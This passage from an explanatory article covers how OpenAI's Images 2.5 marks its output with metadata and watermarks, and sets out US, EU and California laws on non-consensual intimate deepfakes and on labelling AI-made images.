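Metadata is easy to lose by accident. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and some websites remove it from uploaded pictures. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the image. OpenAI therefore uses both, and accepts that there is no single solution.

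The marks can help a victim prove that a picture is fake, but they don't prevent anyone from making it. Most people who see a picture in a group chat won't check it for a watermark, and a sexualised picture can be humiliating even when everyone knows it's fake. A picture without a mark may still be fake, since other image tools may not add one.

Many Sora videos also had a visible, moving watermark. The system card for Images 2.5 mentions no visible label. A label across the middle of a coat would make a try-on less useful.

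### Laws on intimate deepfakes and labelling

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a US federal crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of an identifiable person without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required social networks and similar platforms to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

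The Act covers publishing or threatening to publish an intimate picture, so making one and keeping it private does not break this law. The Act defines an intimate picture as one that shows nudity or sexual conduct. A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini would usually not qualify, though harassment laws might apply. Separate federal laws cover CSAM.

A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalize creating and publicly sharing sexually explicit fakes of someone without their consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to put it into national law. In May 2026, after the Grok scandal, EU negotiators also agreed to amend the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to ban AI systems that make non-consensual intimate pictures or child sexual abuse material. The agreement gives companies until 2 December 2026 to comply.

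Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that provide image generators to mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-made. Standard editing that doesn't substantially change a picture is exempt, but replacing someone's clothes probably goes too far to qualify. The May agreement gave companies extra time only for systems already on the market by 2 August, and OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September. The provenance marks in Images 2.5 are the kind of measure Article 50 requires.

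Article 50 also requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they did so, unless they are acting privately. A shopper who posts a try-on picture for friends therefore does not have to label it under the Act, but a clothing shop that uses a realistic one in an advertisement might have to.

California's AI Transparency Act, which was also due to take effect on 2 August 2026, requires large AI companies to put hidden marks in their pictures and offer a free tool for detecting them. The companies must also let users choose whether to add a visible label.
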